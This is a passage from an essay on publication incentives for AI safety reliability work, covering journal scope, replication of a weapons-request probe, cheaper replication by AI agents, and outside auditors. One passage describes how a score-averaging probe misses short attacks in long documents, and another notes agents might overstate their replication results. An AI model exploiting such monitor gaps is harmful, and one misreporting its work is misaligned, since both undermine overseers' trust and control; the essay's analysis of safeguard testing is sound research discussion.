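In its later statement of scope, the Alignment Journal is more open to work that isn't new. It does not strictly require scientific novelty, and it wants more negative results, including refutations of published work. If a paper's code or data are unavailable, the reviewer should warn readers in the public assessment.

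But a submission has to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors will usually decline, without sending them to reviewers, papers on "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance", attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and tests of a model that bring no conceptual advance. Under these rules, they might well have declined the 2020 paper that made RLHF work for summaries, since much of its progress came from better data and better-managed labellers. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, now advises the journal.

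A study that ran the weapons probe on 3,000 fresh requests would probably fare as follows:

| Venue | If the probe works as reported | If the probe fails in some languages |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR | Possible, if the study has lessons for other researchers | Likely, if the study is sound |
| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Possible after TMLR accepts it, if the original is recent and from a leading venue | The same |
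| Refutations track (proposed) | Poor fit, because there is nothing to correct | Good fit, if the original was influential |
| Two-step system (proposed) | Good fit, if the study follows a registered plan | The same |
| Alignment Journal | Probably declined without review | Possible, if the paper explains the failure in a way that applies to other models |

The last cell matters because some failures have general explanations. For example, a probe that averages its scores across a document will miss a short attack if the document is long enough, whichever model it reads. A paper that proved this and worked out the consequences might suit the Alignment Journal, but one that only counted the misses would not, even though a company needs that count first.

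TMLR is therefore currently the most realistic place to publish a reliability study. This division of labour is defensible, since the Alignment Journal exists for theoretical work that other venues neglect. But it also makes the Alignment Journal a poor test of the novelty argument, because the journal could succeed completely without giving anyone a reason to finish a prototype.

The journal is also at a very early stage. It began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone "sometime in October" 2026. It is unclear whether it has done so.

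### Cheaper replication with AI agents

Researchers might do more replications without any new reward if each one took less work. For the challenge in which coding agents examined 2,226 ICML papers, Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. That is at most $15,000, or less than $7 per paper, not counting what participants spent on their own agents. That doesn't buy much time on the chips that large models need, and the organisers asked participants to record any simplifications.

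AI agents are better at carrying out a plan than at deciding what to study. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many recent evaluations have found that agents can make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. In two case studies of open-ended research, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

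Agents should be better at replication than at invention because the paper specifies what result to look for. An agent could easily send 3,000 requests to the weapons probe and count the misses. Choosing requests that resemble a determined attacker's is harder, and the value of the test depends mostly on that choice.

Agents might also overstate their results when they write them up. That would be a serious fault in a replication, which is meant to test whether someone else's claim is too strong. In the corrected version of Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless laboratories did well when every replication earned credit, and cheap agents would make it much easier to produce careless replications in bulk. TMLR's criteria provide a partial defence by warning that a paper written with little or no human involvement is unlikely to be accepted.

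Faster research may not change researchers' choices much either. If AI agents cut a reliability study from nine months to three, they may also cut a first demonstration from three months to one. Demonstrations would still produce three times as many papers in the same time. The incentive to choose demonstrations would weaken only if agents sped up testing more than inventing, which is plausible given their current strengths.

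The benefit to a company is clearer, because it doesn't need its tests to lead to publications. It could have AI agents rebuild ten published probes and compare them on its own traffic for what one or two used to cost. If companies start doing this, a university team that stops at a prototype would do less harm, as long as it releases enough detail for an agent to rebuild the method.

### Outside auditors

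Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company must also form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

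The deadlines come from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and Faisal reports that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

Auditors could still create demand for reliability without relying on journals. Suppose an auditor asks how often a company's probe misses weapons requests, and won't accept a perfect score on 20 requests as evidence. To support a claim that the probe misses fewer than one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent tests without a miss. It would then have a reason to pay for the dull testing that a PhD student can't justify spending time on.

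How much this helps will depend on what the auditors ask for. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one who checks whether the company followed its procedures over one who tries to break its safeguards. The auditors will also examine the companies' own models, so a university prototype that no company uses would not be tested. If the results stay private, other companies and researchers won't learn which methods passed, and smaller companies will still have to rely on the published literature.
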